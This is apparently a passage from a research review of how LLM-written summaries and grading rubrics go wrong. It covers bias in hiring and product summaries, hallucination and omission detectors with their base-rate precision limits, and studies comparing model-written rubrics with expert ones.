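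This overlap makes a simple screening test possible. An employer could generate each summary twice and send the application to a human reader if the evaluation changes a lot. Nobody would need to know or guess the applicant's ethnicity.

The published rates imply that false alarms would be rare. For agency in Gemma's summaries, 26% of groups were sensitive to the name, and 82% of those were also unstable on a rerun. That is 21% of all groups, the same as the total share that were unstable on a rerun, so nearly every group that failed the rerun test was also sensitive to the name.

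However, the test would probably miss more cases than the overlap suggests. The study counted a group as unstable if the summary changed under any of the eight names, but an employer would rerun only the applicant's real name.

The overlap also limits how much of the instability one can attribute to names. If a summary changes when the input is identical, it would probably also change with a different postcode or an extra comma. Names do seem to have some effect in the three open models, where changing the name caused large shifts more often than rerunning did. But the reruns used a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so almost any edit to the input might have caused large shifts more often than rerunning. A better control would swap one White man's name for another's, but the eight copies did not include such a pair.

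Nghiem and colleagues report that large shifts were rarer between names of the same race, and that the difference in length between two names had no effect. They take this as evidence that the demographic contrast matters. However, names of the same race in the study also shared a surname, so less of the text changed between them.

The simulation is also limited by its synthetic résumés, American names and jobs, 2024 models and lack of human recruiters. Nghiem and colleagues expect real résumés to show more bias because they contain more clues to a person's background, which is plausible but was not tested. The flip rates are also weak evidence of how often a recruiter would change a decision.

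*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) supports the idea that wording can sway a model's verdict. It compared models' recommendations when the same probabilities were presented as gains and as losses. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of 6,644 cases, but nearly always to or from "uncertain", and in only 42 cases between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. In a matched comparison, converting the probabilities to a standard form reduced the rate of change from 34.2% to 6.7%. The experiment varied the wording deliberately, so it does not show how often a summariser would introduce such a difference by accident.

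### Shoppers who read summaries

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested how changed framing affects people. An earlier version of this work found a change of tone in about a fifth of summaries, and the figure rose to 26.4% when two more models were added. In the test, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or LLM summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original.

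The paper's abstract describes this as being "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. This is a large effect, but it comes from unusual summaries. Alessa and colleagues deliberately chose examples with extreme changes in framing, such as from negative to positive, a reversal they had found in at most 2.2% of summaries. If only those summaries affected purchases, and each raised the share of buyers by 32 points, the average effect across all summaries would be less than one percentage point. Milder changes in tone could add to this, but the experiment did not measure their effect. The area chair for the paper's peer review also described the experiment as a "pilot study".

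A larger experiment gives a better idea of when a summary matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 278 people in the United States. Participants imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they read the seller's description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, then whichever they had not yet seen. After each step, they rated how likely they were to buy the product.

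The researchers took summaries from Amazon and reversed the judgements in them by hand to create a positive and a negative version of each. The camera's autofocus, for example, was fast in one version and slow in the other. The two versions were otherwise nearly identical, so the experiment isolates the effect of slant. It does not compare a faithful summary with a faulty one.

On average, a summary shifted purchase intent towards its own sentiment by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but negative summaries had a much larger effect than positive ones. In the paper's regression, a negative summary lowered purchase intent by about 1.35 points if people saw it before the reviews and by 0.56 if they saw it afterwards. A positive summary raised it by 0.3 and 0.2 points respectively. People had already read the seller's description, which may have left them fairly keen on the product and given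 a positive summary less room to raise their scores.

When the summary and the reviews conflicted, the reviews influenced people roughly twice as much as the summary did. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. This is encouraging for anyone who reads both, but the experiment required everyone to read the reviews, and many people who see a summary on a website will read only that.

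Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. In 27.8% of the purchase judgements, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in 4.8%. Telling people to be sceptical of AI summaries may therefore have little effect, because these participants already said they preferred the reviews.

Neither experiment involved real purchases. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, looked for an effect on sales at Amazon, which introduced its summaries in August 2023. Amazon's software extracts the most common keywords from a product's reviews, rates the tone of the reviews that mention them, and uses a small language model to turn the results into a paragraph. Zhai and Ching argue that this gives fake reviews too much weight. Paid reviewers tend to praise the same general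 merits, so their phrases become the common keywords, and the summary leaves out unusual but informative complaints from genuine customers.

One study found that products more likely to have fake reviews also had more positive summaries than other products with similar star ratings. The pattern disappeared among expensive products, where fake reviews cost sellers more. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of products likely to have fake reviews rose by around 20%. The ranks of products that Amazon sells itself, which rarely have fake reviews, fell by around 10%.

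This is the best evidence here that a faulty summary in a deployed system affects real choices, but Zhai and Ching inferred the link from sales ranks and did not observe shoppers reading the summaries. Another change on the site or in the sellers' tactics could have helped the same products at the same time.

It is also hard to tell which purchases in these studies were mistakes, since a buyer might have liked the product anyway. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) measured the accuracy of people's decisions. People who used an LLM finished faster than those who used a traditional search engine and were about as accurate when its information was reliable, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. The tool answered questions rather than summarising a particular document, but someone who decides from a summary without opening the source faces a similar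 danger.

### Doctors and expert readers

Doctors sometimes ignore the summaries they receive, which protects them from the summaries' errors but also means they get no benefit. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians filled in questionnaires about patients' charts, and summaries did not save them significant time. Their comments suggest that some disregarded the summaries after noticing what looked like minor inaccuracies. All of them still said they were likely to use the tool in practice.

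*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* examined a tool that a group of hospitals had already built into its records system, and found that missing information was the main problem. The omissions are documented in a tool that doctors use at work, but the harm to their decisions is an inference. Only a few physicians checked the output, and the tool may have omitted some information because it never received the relevant notes.

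Some errors in such summaries could affect treatment if nobody caught them. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot at a breast surgery practice in which GPT-4o prepared patient histories from PDF records. Clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found 45% of the summaries insufficiently thorough. A few of the errors were relevant to treatment. The 40% figure reflects only errors that clinicians noticed, and it does not show how many they missed or whether any patient's treatment changed.

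The alternative to an AI summary is often a human one. In the test on simulated primary care records, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. They rated the AI's summary higher overall in 25 of the 70 cases, and in one of these the clinician had left out something significant. To find out whether AI summaries worsen its decisions, a hospital would have to compare doctors who use them with doctors who use the existing human summaries and with doctors who read the whole record.

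*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) measured readers' opinions of abstracts of scientific papers. The 69 readers, who all had a background in machine learning, saw three abstracts of each paper: the original, a version that Llama 3.1 8B had edited, and one that the model had written from the full paper. They could not reliably tell which was which. They rated the edited abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones worst.

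The trust rating included whether readers trusted the research itself. The research was the same in each case, so editing the abstract alone seems to have made readers trust the research more. That could matter to a reviewer who forms a first impression from the abstract, but the study did not ask anyone to accept or reject a paper. Readers' guesses about authorship also affected their ratings, whether or not the guesses were right.

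Dou and colleagues found that legal summaries left out settlements. These omissions could easily lead a lawyer to give a client bad advice, but this study, too, did not test what a lawyer would do with the summaries.

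## How can a summary be checked before someone relies on it?

The usual method is to check a summary one claim at a time. Suppose the tenant's summary contains the sentence "The landlord inspected on 20 May, eight days after the tenant first reported the leak." A checker splits it into a claim about the inspection date and a claim about the eight-day gap. It then searches the file for relevant passages and finds the inspection log, which supports the date, and the tenant's first letter, dated 12 March, which contradicts the gap. The checker can then correct the sentence, flag it for the caseworker or block the whole summary until someone fixes it.

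Summaries from newer models still need such checks. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara that tests how faithfully models summarise a document they are given. The latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5% to 19.2%.

### Splitting and testing

Models split text into claims quite reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the original responses. They found one claim that misreported the text, three claims that were missing, and 13 that made no sense on their own. *CREDENCE* (2026) illustrates this last problem with a sentence about Einstein. When the sentence is split, its second half becomes "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check until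 "He" is replaced with his name.

The next step is to test entailment, meaning whether someone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model for this. Its training data included documents GPT-4 wrote so that a fact followed only from two sentences together, and versions GPT-4 rewrote with one of those sentences missing, so that the claim lost its support. The trained model reads a document and a claim and produces a score, normally from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as "supported", and any other score counts as "unsupported", whether the document contradicts the claim or never mentions it.

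A summary can be hard to check because a single sentence may mix true and false claims. In one of the paper's examples, a summary says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert disagrees about labour but says of the weather, "I understand." Of the sentence's four claims, only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is wrong.

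Researchers usually score checkers by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker clears and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. On a collection of ten datasets, the best MiniCheck model scored 74.7% and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, but MiniCheck cost less than a four-hundredth as much. Splitting sentences into single facts before checking them raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and made checking two to four times as expensive. Splitting a long summary into sentences may be more worthwhile. GauntletScore, a commercial checker that combines three models, does this. It correctly judged 15 news summaries that one of its component models got wrong, and Hobbs and Hinson credit the splitting for eight of them.

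GauntletScore reached 79.5% in November 2026 on a version of the benchmark with one more dataset, matching the best single model. Long sources are still hard to check. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark of financial filings on which detection got worse as the text grew from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, so a checker depends on an earlier search finding the right passage.

### Why most flags can be wrong

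A detector with good error rates can still raise mostly false alarms, because most claims in a summary are true. Suppose a summary makes 200 claims and 6 are false. The detector catches 80% of the false claims and clears 95% of the true ones. It therefore flags

0.80 × 6 = 4.8 false claims and 0.05 × 194 = 9.7 true ones,

or 14.5 claims in all, of which only a third deserve it. In the usual terms, recall is 80% and precision is 33%. Even if the detector caught all six false claims, precision would rise only to 38%. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 50%.

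Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, published enough detail to do the same calculation for their checker. The table shows the checker's results on five of the test's datasets. The last column is calculated from the same error rates, on the assumption that only 3% of claims are unsupported, as in the example.

| Text checked | Unsupported claims in the test | Recall | Precision | Precision at 3% unsupported |
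|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 49% | 85% | 70% | 7% |
| Interview summaries (MediaSum) | 24% | 58% | 67% | 17% |
| Meeting summaries (MeetingBank) | 19% | 73% | 60% | 16% |
| Longer news summaries (CNN) | 10% | 58% | 57% | 26% |
| Text written from retrieved documents (RAGTruth) | 8% | 91% | 34% | 16% |

Balanced accuracy hides this problem because it gives the two rates equal weight however rare errors are. On RAGTruth, GauntletScore beat one of its component models by two points. It caught about 150 more unsupported claims but raised nearly 1,200 more false alarms.

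A flag gives a human reviewer a reason to check the source, but on its own it is weak evidence that the claim is false. Reading the 14 or 15 flagged claims is much quicker than reading all 200, especially if each flag comes with the relevant passage. Automatically deleting every flagged claim would remove about ten true statements along with five false ones, creating omissions. The reviewer also needs to know that an average of 1.2 false claims were not flagged. Hobbs and Hinson warn that people learn to ignore a checker that raises false alarms, which would waste the correct flags too.

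How readily a checker should flag a sentence depends on how the summary will be used. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs an LLM judge to label a sentence unfaithful "when in doubt". That is sensible for a drug dose, where a missed error could be dangerous, but in a long routine file it could produce too many flags for the reviewer to check.

Automatic correction can work when the facts are in a database. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, had models explain Formula 1 race strategy and checked their claims against timing data. Giving GPT-5.4-mini a list of its mistakes and missing facts raised the share of its claims supported by the data from 64% to 88%. The same kind of check guided the corrections and scored them, so the score would not reflect errors that the check doesn't cover.

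### Checking without the source

Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model instead of checking the summary against its source. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested 13 such methods at the bank BNY. One of their datasets contains 171 summaries of invented financial texts, full of traps such as similar company names and nearly equal figures. To label the summaries, GPT-4.1 compared each one with its source twice, looking for ten types of error, such as swapped entities, dropped negations and lost qualifiers. If it found an error either time, the summary counted as hallucinated. This rule misses fewer errors than a single comparison would but produces more false alarms, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

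The 13 detectors then predicted these labels from the model's confidence in its words and from differences between ten versions of each summary. Pawar and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated summary a higher score than a clean one, so guessing would get 0.5. The detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.75 on summaries by GPT-5.4, and between 0.47 and 0.61 on those by GPT-4.1-mini. Allowing more false alarms hardly increased the number of hallucinations they caught.

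In 99% of the hallucinated cases, an embedding comparison counted all ten versions as having the same meaning. Embeddings may barely change when a figure in a paragraph does, so the versions may not all have contained the same mistake. Still, the result is a reason for caution about screening by repeated runs, which can expose unstable wording but will miss an error that the model makes every time. A checker should compare the summary with the source when it is available.

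### Accurate claims, misleading summary

Suppose the summary of the tenant's file reads: "The landlord booked a plumber. The tenant cancelled the appointment and continued to complain." The file supports every claim, but it also shows that the landlord gave her two hours' notice while she was at work, that she asked for another date the same afternoon, and that nobody replied. The complaints were two emails asking for a new appointment. A claim checker would pass the summary, but a caseworker who read only it would probably blame the tenant.

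In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) show how much harder omissions are to detect than additions. They took Mozilla bug reports and used a model to add, remove or reorder content in one of three sections. They then trained small open models to detect whether a summary had an error and identify its location and type. The best model, Ministral-3B, had the following results.

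| What the detector had to identify | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the steps to reproduce the bug | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Error in the actual behaviour | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Error in the expected behaviour | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Added content | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Reordered content | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Removed content | 0.83 | 0.38 |

About half the summaries in the data had an error added on purpose, so the detector's precision would be lower where errors are rarer. Its low recall for removed content matters more. When Nirujan and colleagues read real summaries that Llama 3.2 had written of 80 reports, they found missing information in 47.9% and fabrications in 12.3%. Their detector was therefore worst at catching the most common fault in practice, and they have not yet tested it on real errors.

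If a score counts only unsupported claims, a summary can score better by leaving facts out. In Santillana's Portuguese test, Grok 4.3 was the most precise model, with 89% of its claims correct, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last when coverage counted as much as precision. In English it covered 84%. Average coverage in English fell from 60% to 47% when models were told to state every fact they could support.

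### Looking for what is missing

A coverage check reverses the entailment test by extracting claims from the source and testing whether the summary supports each one. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method and shows that the score can depend on which model extracts the claims. GPT-4o found an average of 22 claims in an article, while Gemma 27B found 14. A summary that covered ten claims from each list would score 45% with GPT-4o's list and 71% with Gemma's. A good summary also leaves out most of its source, so the checker needs to know which omissions matter.

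*OmitEHR* checks summaries for important omissions using a model trained on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new summary, the model picks the 100 most important sentences in the notes, and an LLM checks whether the summary covers them. This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten top-ranked omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed 56.4% as clinically meaningful, and both confirmed 28.4%. When an LLM judged importance instead of the tool, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. The tool's flags are useful by the standard of the base-rate example, but the study did not measure how many omissions it missed. The study also didn't include trivial omissions as decoys, so nobody knows how readily the clinicians would have confirmed them. A model that learns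 from doctors' summaries will probably learn to overlook whatever doctors habitually leave out.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a summary covers a particular fact, such as a quantity. They change the fact in the source and measure how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. The drop should be larger if the summary contains the fact. They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, with the fact present in one summary of each pair and missing from the other. The size of the drop also depends on wording, so they do not treat it as the probability that the summary covers the fact. Someone must choose which fact to test, so the method is better suited to checking a short list of essential facts than to finding unexpected omissions.

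### Separating facts from evaluation

Coverage checks would find the missing request for a new appointment, but they would not flag the wording "continued to complain". Claim checkers may ignore such wording by design. For example, the judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* includes the instruction that "only factual content matters". Asking a summariser to be neutral is also unreliable, since none of the mitigations Alessa and colleagues tried worked in every case.

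A more promising remedy is to have the model extract facts into fixed fields, and either write any evaluation separately or leave it to the reader. The evidence is indirect. In the hiring study, changing the name mainly affected the evaluative sentence, and in the lawsuit study, extracting items one by one recovered many more facts than writing a summary in one go. Neither study tested whether separating facts from evaluation leads to better decisions. The choice of fields can also introduce a slant, for example if the form has a space for cancelled appointments but none for how much notice was given.

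*Attributable by Construction* (2026) builds summaries from claims that stay attached to their source passages. On news articles, its summaries scored 0.91 for faithfulness, compared with 0.85 for the next-best system. The system filters its claims with models similar to those that produced the score, which may have inflated it. The more practical benefit is that every sentence links to its evidence.

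### Do people follow the links?

Most people rarely check a summary against its sources. In one month of browsing data from 900 Americans, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found clicks on cited sources in only about 1% of visits to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that people in a user study used chatbots' references more often, but still less than 25% of the time on every system. Use was highest on ChatGPT, where the rate was about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking one. Users remained highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

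These people were mostly looking things up. A caseworker who has to sign a decision might check more. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 participants clicked on search results about as often with an AI summary as without one, though such a small experiment could easily miss a difference. But professional duty doesn't guarantee checking. The peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had growing reasons to distrust citations, yet checking them had little place in the review process. They were also reluctant to leave the checking to AI.

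Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggested making summaries easier to check by showing the relevant quotation, so the reader doesn't have to search a long document. A quotation can still mislead if the next paragraph changes its meaning, as the tenant's email would change the meaning of her cancellation.

Some of the peer reviewers proposed dividing the work so that people check the most important citations. In the housing case, the caseworker could open the file for every date that decides a criterion and every finding about safety, whether or not the checker had flagged it, and then read a few unflagged passages at random. An ombudsman could test whether this works by planting known errors and omissions in practice files and counting how many the caseworkers catch with and without the links.

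## What do language models get wrong when they write rubrics?

Rubrics usually have no source to check against, so researchers compare a generated rubric with one that people wrote for the same task, or test whether it leads a judge to the right verdict. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does both, using 1,147 pairs of responses to requests in chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following and safety. Each pair has a label for the response that people preferred.

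### Pairs chosen to mislead

The pairs came from three existing collections, and the researchers kept only hard ones. In some, the worse response looked more impressive because it was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. In others, a response reached its conclusion through faulty reasoning, or the request was complicated or left something unstated. For example, someone who asks for an explanation of blockchain for their grandparents wants no jargon, even if they don't say so.

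Experts then wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the responses, so they could not tailor the criteria to the better one. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping the criteria they shared. Most of the finished rubrics had four to six yes-or-no criteria.

Each judge chose between the two responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often it picked the response that people preferred, compared with 50% for guessing.

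| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between the rubrics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |

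DeepSeek gained 19 points from its own rubrics, but no other model gained more than 6.5. The others may have gained less because they overlooked the same requirements when writing rubrics as when judging. A newer model, GPT-5.4, did no better. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports that it scored 60.3% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human ones.

Extra computation did not help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics per request and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57%. Having the models refine their rubrics changed accuracy by a point or less. Yet Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria picked at random from the human rubric. Although the generated rubrics had plenty of criteria, they were missing the decisive ones.

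People also did badly with the generated rubrics, so the judges were not the main problem. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but 61% with Gemini's. Gemini judged the same pairs and was right 83% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 54% with its own.

### Marks for a false claim and an invented number

One user in the benchmark asked for "generic java code" to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format and "handle all the cases". No short program can do this because the two systems differ too much. The human-written rubric therefore requires a response to state that covering every case is unrealistic, specify which queries it supports, and implement those.

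The generated rubric required the converter to handle literally "all the cases" and to use particular tools that the user never mentioned, such as the JSqlParser library. One response offered a partial converter and claimed it handled everything. The other explained the difficulty and proposed a converter for a limited set of queries. People preferred the honest response, but the judge with the generated rubric rejected it as incomplete and accepted the false claim.

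In another case, a user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The answer depends on the interest rate, which the user left out. A lump sum of 120,000 with interest added yearly grows to about 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%. The human rubric gives credit for noticing the missing rate and asking for it, while the generated one checks only the arithmetic. A response that assumed 3% and did the sum correctly therefore scored higher under the generated rubric than one that asked for the rate.

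Both generated rubrics accept the premise of the request and list what a complete answer would contain. Each criterion looks sensible on its own, so someone reading the rubric without thinking hard about the request might well approve it.

### Safety

The same habit is most harmful when the right response is a refusal. One request in the benchmark asked for a detailed, fetishistic description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human rubric requires a brief and respectful refusal. The generated rubric has criteria for whether the response describes the neck and feet in sensory detail and follows the requested story in full, but none for whether to answer at all. A judge that follows it will choose the explicit response.

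On the safety pairs, judges were 25% to 39% accurate with generated rubrics and 89% to 95% accurate with human ones. So with generated rubrics, they picked, well over half the time, the response that people had rejected. The difference is far too large to be chance, even with only about 80 safety pairs.

However, the generated rubrics may not have caused these errors. GPT-4o-mini scored 33% on the safety pairs with no rubric and 31% to 35% with rubrics it wrote itself, and DeepSeek's results were similar. The rubrics mostly failed to correct a preference the judges already had. They could still do harm by making a wrong verdict look principled, since a reviewer would see a list of criteria and a mark for each.

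The exact figures also depend on the set-up. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.0% on safety with its own rubrics, about twice its score in the original study, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.2%. Both scores were still far below the 92.5% that the paper reports with human rubrics.

### When does a criterion count as a hallucination?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics criterion by criterion, using two measures:

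rubric recall = human criteria that match at least one generated criterion / all human criteria

hallucination rate = generated criteria that match no human criterion / all generated criteria.

Suppose people wrote five criteria and a model wrote ten. If three of the model's criteria match two of the human ones, recall is 40% and the hallucination rate is 70%.

As in *RubricRAG*, a "hallucination" here is any criterion that the human rubric lacks, even a reasonable one such as whether the savings answer explains compound interest. The matching is also strict, because an LLM accepts two criteria as a match only if they would pass and fail essentially the same responses. For example, "Is the explanation detailed?" does not match "Does it mention concept X?". People agreed with the LLM's decisions on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria.

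The table gives the results for five published ways of prompting a model to write a rubric. The version of OpenRubrics included here is given only the request.

| Method | Average number of criteria | Rubric recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
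| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

Long rubrics are bound to have a high hallucination rate. If the human rubric has five criteria, a generated list of 15 that matches each of them once will still have a hallucination rate of 67%. CheckEval and OpenRubrics scored close to that. RocketEval's result is more worrying, because its lists were about as short as the human ones and still missed nearly two thirds of the human criteria.

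A different measure suggests that far fewer criteria are made up. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, from 1 (irrelevant or made up) to 5. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of generated criteria and 10.1% of human ones. It also rated how rigid each criterion was, and judged 13.7% of generated criteria and 8.4% of human ones to be strict about something unimportant. These ratings come from only one model, but they suggest a much smaller gap between models and experts than a hallucination rate of 70% does.

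The measured overlap between model-written and expert rubrics can differ several-fold depending on how strictly criteria are matched. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B write rubrics for 105 health questions that already had expert rubrics. The overlap was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 when an LLM rated how similar the criteria were, but as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically entail the other.

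They therefore devised a test that does not rely on matching. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, then edited its answer as little as possible so that it met every criterion in the generated rubric. If that rubric captures what the experts wanted, the edited answer should also meet more of the expert criteria than the original. With rubrics by Opus 5, the edited answers met a net 11% of the expert criteria that the originals had failed. With the other two models' rubrics, the gain was not distinguishable from zero.

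Edits in the other direction had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6-Terra made its answers fail every generated criterion, they also lost 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met. This alone is weak evidence for the rubrics, because a thoroughly spoiled answer would fail almost any sensible rubric. But edits for one criterion at a time showed a similar pattern. Fixing a generated criterion that the original answer failed had no effect on the expert score in 82% to 87% of cases, while breaking one that it met had no effect in 47% to 57%. These rubrics may therefore be good enough for detecting that a chatbot's answers have got worse, but poor guides to improving them.

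### Mistakes with a good rubric

Even with human-written rubrics, the best judges in RubricBench were wrong about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways judges misapply correct rubrics.

Sometimes the judge finds that a response fails an essential criterion and chooses it anyway. One rubric required a complete replacement for a function in a program. The judge noted that one response supplied only a fragment, but preferred it for its better explanation. In another case, a user wanted a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge found that neither response met the NFL requirement and chose the one that met four of the five criteria. Averaging scores across the criteria would give the same verdict, so an essential requirement needs a separate rule, such as an automatic fail.

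A rubric can also fail to separate two answers. Two answers about hydration both met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie by choosing the one that "aligns more with healthy hydration practices", a standard that was not in the rubric. The score would still look like a product of the rubric.

Another of these errors involves the request for an SQL converter. One response did not compile, and the other compiled but had only comments where the conversion code should have been. The judge chose the second because it compiled, which the researchers count as a mistake. It is unclear whether these are the two responses from the earlier example, where people preferred the one with "functional code". If they are, the label on this pair is open to dispute.

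### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) classify such faults in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, using a taxonomy they call RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy). Experts criticised 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models, and grouped their criticisms until new rubrics stopped producing new categories. The first three faults in the table make scores inconsistent between graders, while the rest can produce consistent scores that measure the wrong thing.

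| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Nothing defines an evaluative word | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact but has nothing to check it against | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices, with no totals supplied |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | Ten points if a summary is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging" |
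| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the user asked for | The user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Rigid | The rubric is stricter than the request | Code to read a data file must use one particular library |
| Redundant criteria | Several criteria reward the same quality | Separate points for "clear writing", "clarity of prose" and being "easy to understand" |
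| Hackable | Padding can earn full marks | At least ten pros and ten cons, whether or not they are relevant |
| Misaligned | The rubric measures the wrong goal | A haiku about winter needs five academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points can outweigh the main one | In a decision memo, five points for the file name and one for the recommendation |

In the last example, the rubric also gives five points for clear headings and five for reporting an error figure. A memo that left out the decision could still earn 15 of the 16 points.

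The generated rubrics in RubricBench fit several of these categories. The SQL rubric is rigid about tools and misaligned because it assumes the task is possible, and the savings rubric has no criterion for the missing interest rate. *RubricRAG* adds that models given only a question tend to write generic, under-specified criteria, often in subjective language.

Aich and colleagues tested whether software can detect these faults. They took 60 rubrics written by experts and had a model add one kind of fault at a time. A simple classifier then tried to identify the fault from 17 measurements of the rubric, such as the relevance and overlap of its criteria. It was right for 75.0% of the rubrics, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics directly. Opus recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound and missed every case of ungrounded verification.

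This comparison favours the classifier, because its data showed how each measurement had changed from the original rubric, and a newly generated rubric has no clean original to compare against. One of the measurements was also misleading. Merging several criteria into one made a rubric appear more relevant, because the merged criterion touched on more of the task. A developer who selected rubrics by average relevance would therefore end up with rubrics whose criteria had been merged.

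The experts' own rubrics had faults too. To find out whether the weights made sense, the researchers asked a panel of five whether each criterion was essential, and calculated a content validity ratio:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the size of the panel and n is the number who said yes. The ratio is 1 if all five agree, 0.2 if three do and −1 if none do. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, criteria with higher ratios tended to have lower weights. The paper describes these rubrics as weighted backwards. But the panel members were personas played by a language model, so the finding may partly reflect a disagreement between the model and the experts.

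### Faults in doctors' rubrics

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) looked for such faults in rubrics that researchers already use to test medical chatbots. They used an earlier, eight-category version of RIFT, which treats misaligned and rigid criteria as one fault. Their main test was on HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria written by physicians for 525 conversations.

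GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of these criteria as misaligned or rigid, 40.7% as subjective, 29.6% as non-atomic and 23.3% as ungrounded. It also flagged a missing criterion in 97.7% of the conversations. Some of these flags are probably wrong. A physician may include a requirement because it matters medically, even though the user never mentioned it, and a model could wrongly flag that criterion as misaligned.

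Other models gave very different figures. The share of hackable rubrics ranged from 1.6% to 41.9% across five detector models, and average agreement on which items had a given fault was poor (kappa between 0.08 and 0.30). But the same models agreed well on whether a response met a criterion (0.74 to 0.88). When a fault counted only if at least three of the five models found it, misaligned or rigid criteria fell to 55.9%, subjective ones to 16.4% and non-atomic ones to 11.3%.

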